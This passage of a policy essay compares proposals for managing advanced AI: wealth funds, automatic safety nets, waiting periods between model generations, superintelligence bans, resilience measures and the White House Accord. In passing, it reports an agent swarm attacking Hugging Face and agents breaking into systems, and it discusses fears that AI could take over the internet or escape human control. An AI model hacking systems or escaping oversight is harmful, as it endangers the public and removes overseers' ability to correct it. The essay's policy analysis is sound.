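- Tax changes would raise more from capital, through higher taxes on the largest capital gains, on lasting profits from AI and on automated labour. Otherwise programmes that depend on taxing wages, such as Social Security, would run short as wages shrank.
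- An automatic safety net would add quick cash payments, more flexible unemployment benefits and training vouchers when indicators of disruption crossed set thresholds. It would withdraw them when conditions improved.

A simple formula gives what a fund could pay:

payment per person = F × r / N

F is the size of the fund, r is the share of it that the government pays out each year, and N is the number of people. To keep its value, the fund has to earn at least r after inflation. With 340 million people, roughly the population of the United States, the yearly payments are:

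| Size of fund | Pays out 3 per cent | Pays out 5 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $88 | $147 |
| $10 trillion | $882 | $1,471 |
| $50 trillion | $4,412 | $7,353 |
| $100 trillion | $8,824 | $14,706 |

Norway's fund, one of the largest in the world, would fall near the top of this table. A payment of $12,000 a year is less than a full-time job at the federal minimum wage pays. Yet at a 4 per cent payout, it would require a fund of $102 trillion, more than three times the annual output of the American economy.

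Altman has suggested building such a fund by making companies above a certain value hand over shares worth 2.5 per cent of that value every year, according to Gardels in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*. After ten years the fund would own about 22 per cent of each company (1 − 0.975^10). If those companies were together worth $50 trillion, a 4 per cent payout would give each person about $1,300 a year, or about $5,300 if AI had raised the companies' value to $200 trillion. The fund therefore works partly as insurance, since it pays most when AI produces vast profits. But with the companies worth $50 trillion, it would pay only about $150 in its first year, so people who lost their jobs early would need other help.

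Critics on the right object to the proposed taxes and to having governments manage the wealth fund. In *Sam Altman's (Not So) New Deal for Superintelligent AI*, published in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, Nicastro (2026) cites evidence linking higher corporate taxes to less research and fewer patents. He also argues that governments whose pension plans are $1.48 trillion in debt should not manage more capital, but he praises portable benefits, which would attach health insurance and pensions to the worker instead of the job. The pension comparison is not quite fair, because those plans promised fixed benefits without setting aside enough money, whereas a wealth fund can pay only what it has.

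Politicians can still divert money from a financially sound fund. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend out of oil wealth since 1982. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of that year's dividend to help close a budget gap, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto the next year. Alaskans could at least vote against the politicians responsible.

Tech Policy Press complains that the fund would work through "vague mechanisms". It also objects that OpenAI ties the promised benefits to a rapid expansion of power supplies and data centres, whose most direct burdens fall on poorer communities. OpenAI would gain from that expansion even if nobody set up the fund. However, OpenAI does name itself among the few firms in which the gains might concentrate.

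Neither side says much about who would control the fund's shares. A government that owned 22 per cent of every large company could pressure them all, including those building its military AI. Norway avoids this at home because its fund buys shares only abroad. An American fund could instead give each citizen voting rights in the companies along with the dividend, which would restore a little of the influence that workers lose.

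The automatic safety net would protect people sooner, if it had the right trigger. The economist Claudia Sahm has proposed sending out payments when the average unemployment rate over three months rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. That trigger would detect an ordinary recession, but it could miss harm from AI. Unemployment among recent graduates did not spike in summer 2026, even while young people were faring worse in jobs exposed to AI. A trigger for AI would also have to track hiring and wages. If AI permanently removed the need for most work, conditions would never improve enough to end the payments, so the safety net would need the same tax base as a permanent income.

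OpenAI also wants employers and unions to try a 32-hour week at full pay. For someone who now works 40 hours, that raises the cost of each hour by 25 per cent. If AI makes the worker at least 25 per cent more productive per hour, the employer loses nothing. If it doesn't, the shorter week gives the employer another reason to replace the worker.

OpenAI reported in June that it had received over 400 responses and was choosing whom to give research grants of up to $100,000.

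### Slowing down or stopping

Money would not help people if they lost control of AI altogether, so others want to delay or forbid superintelligence. The Superintelligence Statement of October 2025 calls for a prohibition until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. The signatories include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and former Obama adviser Susan Rice. People who disagree about so much could sign it partly because it leaves out the practical questions, such as who would decide that a consensus existed.

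In July 2026 employees of the leading AI companies asked for something less drastic in an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier". According to IFP, a Washington think tank, over 1,300 of them want the US government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. The list of signatories at launch, which akrolsmir (2026) saved, has 1,134 entries, almost a quarter of them anonymous.

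Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, went further than most of his rivals in September with *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and he feared that within six to twelve months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face, but more capable, could take over the entire internet. He thinks a slowdown made little sense when people first proposed one in 2023, because nobody could have used the time well. Studying the alignment of models that weak would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models are worth studying, and he thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

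His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in strict order:

1. Every leading company lets outside evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's, as bank supervisors sometimes do.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress. Some forms of agreement are legally difficult, so governments would have to help.
3. Democracies seek agreements with authoritarian states, as far as anybody can check compliance.

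Anthropic committed to the first step, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match it. Outside evaluators have since started work at Anthropic. But thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the companies have not granted the full access they promised, because they also want to protect trade secrets.

On 30 November Amodei turned the plan into proposals for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The most novel would legally require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve the next generation, and the responsible authority could extend the wait (Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026)). The authority could also stop companies from training or deploying a model that failed safety standards.

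A waiting period slows fast development more than slow development. If each generation takes six months, a 90-day wait makes the cycle 50% longer. If AI has cut that to one month, the same wait makes the cycle four times as long. Even if training took no time at all, a company could complete only about four generations a year. A waiting period is therefore a sensible way to limit an intelligence explosion without holding back slower progress much. But companies could get around it by making many small improvements, each below the legal threshold, or by using an older model to start the next generation before the wait was over.

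Anthropic is testing a wait of only 14 days, which would allow up to 26 generations a year. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to better protect the model's weights and improve alignment. Amodei called six weeks very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If so, a company that acts alone can wait only about as long as its lead before rivals catch up.

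OpenAI also suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models after a series of security incidents, and says it lost ground to competitors as a result. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed a more unusual rule in *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's second essay. They want to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, because they think even a perfectly aligned system could escape human control if it did things that people could not understand. This is close to Wang's worry about a handover, but Altman and Brockman also propose a limit.

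They would base the limit partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities p₁ to pₙ, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

If a model gives two words probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8, its perplexity is 4, as if it had been choosing at random among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity. But InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that the numbers are hard to compare between laboratories and do not reflect the gains from step-by-step reasoning. A company could therefore stay within the limit and still make its models much more capable. Outsiders also cannot verify OpenAI's published numbers, because they come from its internal code. OpenAI does not say who would enforce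 the limit.

Between states, verification is harder still. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned biological weapons but provided for no routine inspections, and the Soviet Union secretly ran an enormous programme in violation of it. AI would be easier to inspect in one respect, because inspectors could count the chips that large training runs need. But if algorithms keep getting three times as efficient each year, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 410 in five years. A treaty that limited only hardware would therefore get harder to enforce every year, and a lasting ban would have to restrict research as well. MIRI accepts this, and the international agreement its researchers have drafted would forbid some kinds of AI research.

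Rivals may also refuse. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Trump answered Amodei's September essay with "whoever wins AI wins", and that the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because an authoritarian state might build powerful AI first. thezvi wants him to say whether he would support a pause that included everyone. That is a good question, because fear of rivals is a reason not to stop alone, and a treaty that worked would remove that reason.

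The two governments are now at least talking about AI. IFP recommends using the talks to develop joint guidelines for rapid growth in capabilities and to prepare verification measures, so that a slowdown is possible if both governments later want one. Even people who oppose a slowdown today have reason to support this preparation, since trustworthy inspections would be very hard to design during a crisis.

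### Making society harder to break

Narayanan and Kapoor oppose keeping powerful AI in a few hands, an approach they call nonproliferation. They think it would require intrusive surveillance, concentrate power and make everyone depend on a few companies, so that one failure could hurt all of society. They prefer resilience, which means limiting the damage when something goes wrong. They recommend measures including more technical expertise in government, protection for whistleblowers, mandatory incident reporting, and help for defenders who want to use AI.

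They also think that many safeguards belong outside the model. An AI asked to write a persuasive email to a company's staff often cannot know whether the person asking is a manager or a thief, but the company's mail system can check where the email came from and what any links in it do. This argument is convincing for fraud, but less so for weapons that no later defence can stop.

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi and colleagues similarly argue that developers can restrict a dangerous ability while few of them have it, but that restrictions work less well as costs fall and more people get hold of it. Society then has three ways to respond, which they call avoidance, defence and remedy. For example, criminals might clone a voice to ask someone's grandmother for money. Prosecuting them is avoidance, because it makes attempts less attractive. Having the bank ring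 back before it sends a large sum is defence, because it stops the attempt from doing harm. If the money is sent anyway, refunding it is remedy.

Together the responses can be much stronger than any one of them:

remaining harm = H × (1 − a) × (1 − d) × (1 − m)

Avoidance, defence and remedy each remove a share of the harm left by the stage before. If each removes half, one eighth of the harm that would occur without any response remains. But remedy would remove almost none of the harm from a disaster that kills most people, since hardly anybody would be left to put things right. Resilience is therefore a poor substitute for prevention where a single failure would be irreversible.

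Adapting also takes time. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls the interval between a dangerous ability's first appearance in a leading model and its spread to everyone an "adaptation buffer". If open-weight models trail the best ones by only three months, as Epoch AI estimated in October 2025, a hospital would have about that long to fix its software. Slowing the leading companies delays the start of this buffer, but a short buffer stays short unless the followers slow down too.

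OpenAI's April paper proposes its own resilience measures, including plans for containing dangerous models that have already spread and a system for reporting near misses without punishing the companies that report them. Aviation authorities have long collected such reports, which let them learn from mistakes that caused no deaths. Near-miss reports might have drawn attention to the early signs that OpenAI overlooked before the attack on Hugging Face.

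### What cannot wait

A superintelligence might be very good at designing institutions, so some problems could reasonably wait until it can help. MacAskill and Moorhouse think two kinds of problem need attention sooner. Some arise before then, such as an attempted coup using the AI available at the time. Others can be solved only for a while. For example, an agreement to share power is easier to reach before anyone knows who will come out ahead. They want governments to prepare for both kinds now, and to bring in people who understand AI before a crisis.

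Suppose two countries compete for a prize of 100, the loser gets nothing, and each values a prize at its square root because each additional gain matters less than the one before. With even chances, competing is worth 0.5 × √100 = 5 to each country, while an equal split is worth √50, or about 7.1, so both should agree to share. But a country that puts its chance of winning above about 71 per cent expects to do better by refusing. Every announcement that one side has pulled ahead therefore makes an agreement less likely, and both sides may refuse if both are overconfident.

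Deciding whom military AI should obey is probably the most urgent of these problems. While the army still consists of people and the president still needs the legislature's votes, the legislature can require these systems to refuse unlawful orders. Once a leader has a loyal army of machines, the same law would depend on his consent. The rules for governing a settlement on Mars can wait, unless an early land grab determines them first.

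Early rules can also be bad. A parliament that legislates in 2027 for the AI of 2035 will get much wrong, and lobbyists may write other parts of the law. Parliament can reduce this risk by deciding the principle now and setting dates to review the details. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, a walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello. Institutions' slowness sometimes prevents mistakes, but it also means they need to start early.

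### The White House Accord

What the US government has actually adopted is much more modest. On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page of voluntary commitments. Each company promised four layers of oversight:

1. Internal controls that monitor models for dangerous abilities and stop them from hacking into other systems.
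2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that somebody fixes the problems.

The Accord does not address income or the speed of development, and it gives no authority the power to stop a model. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it also does not appoint a common auditor or specify how to test models. The law firm Crowell & Moring saw the Accord as a retreat, because in June Trump had ordered a voluntary scheme for the government itself to examine leading models before release (*White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026)).

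Letting each company choose its own auditor is a known weakness. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat normally hired and paid their own environmental auditors. In an experiment there, Esther Duflo and colleagues assigned auditors to a random group of factories, paid them from a central pool and had their readings checked. These auditors were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution standard, and the factories cut their pollution. The six companies could adopt the same arrangement without waiting for a law, for instance by paying into a common pool.

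So far the Accord has mostly set deadlines. Officials and companies met on 3 December, and according to CNA the companies committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. They will also "aim" to have their board committees review compliance by then. The Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials whom Trump appointed in October to coordinate federal policy, was due to report 120 days after its appointment, around the start of February. No auditor had to be in place before the end of December, so in early December it was too early to judge whether the audits work.

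According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, the signatories accept that the measures could later become law. The Accord's main use may be as a step toward such a law. Companies that already employ auditors have less reason to fight a law requiring them to, and more reason to want it applied to competitors who never signed.

### The proposals compared

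The judgements in this table assume that governments or companies carry out each proposal competently.

| Proposal | Mutual dependence | Enforcement | Shared beliefs | Needed by | Worth doing without superintelligence? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public wealth fund | Replaces some income, but not the power to strike | No direct effect | Gives people a stake in the rules | Years before wages fall, because it fills slowly | Perhaps; payments would be small |
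| Automatic safety net | Keeps workers afloat between jobs | No direct effect | Reduces fear of losing everything | Before large job losses | Yes |
| Waiting period between models | Delays the loss of bargaining power | Gives evaluators time to find dangerous behaviour | Little effect | Before AI does most AI research | Yes, since it costs little when progress is slow |
| Ban on superintelligence | Protects it only from the most capable AI | Prevents the worst loss of control, if rivals comply | Calms fear, if people trust the inspections | Before anyone is close | No; the inspections would be costly and prevent little |
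| White House Accord | No effect | May catch agents that break into systems | Reassures people if the auditors are independent | Already overdue, given the break-ins of 2026 | Yes, but a law would be stronger |
| Resilience measures | Little effect | Leave police and courts with less harm to deal with | Help people to recognise fakes and fraud | Before dangerous abilities spread | Yes |
| Laws on whom military AI obeys | Protect the votes that could replace lost bargaining power | Keep force under the law | Give people reason to expect that elections will count | Before armies depend on such systems | Yes |
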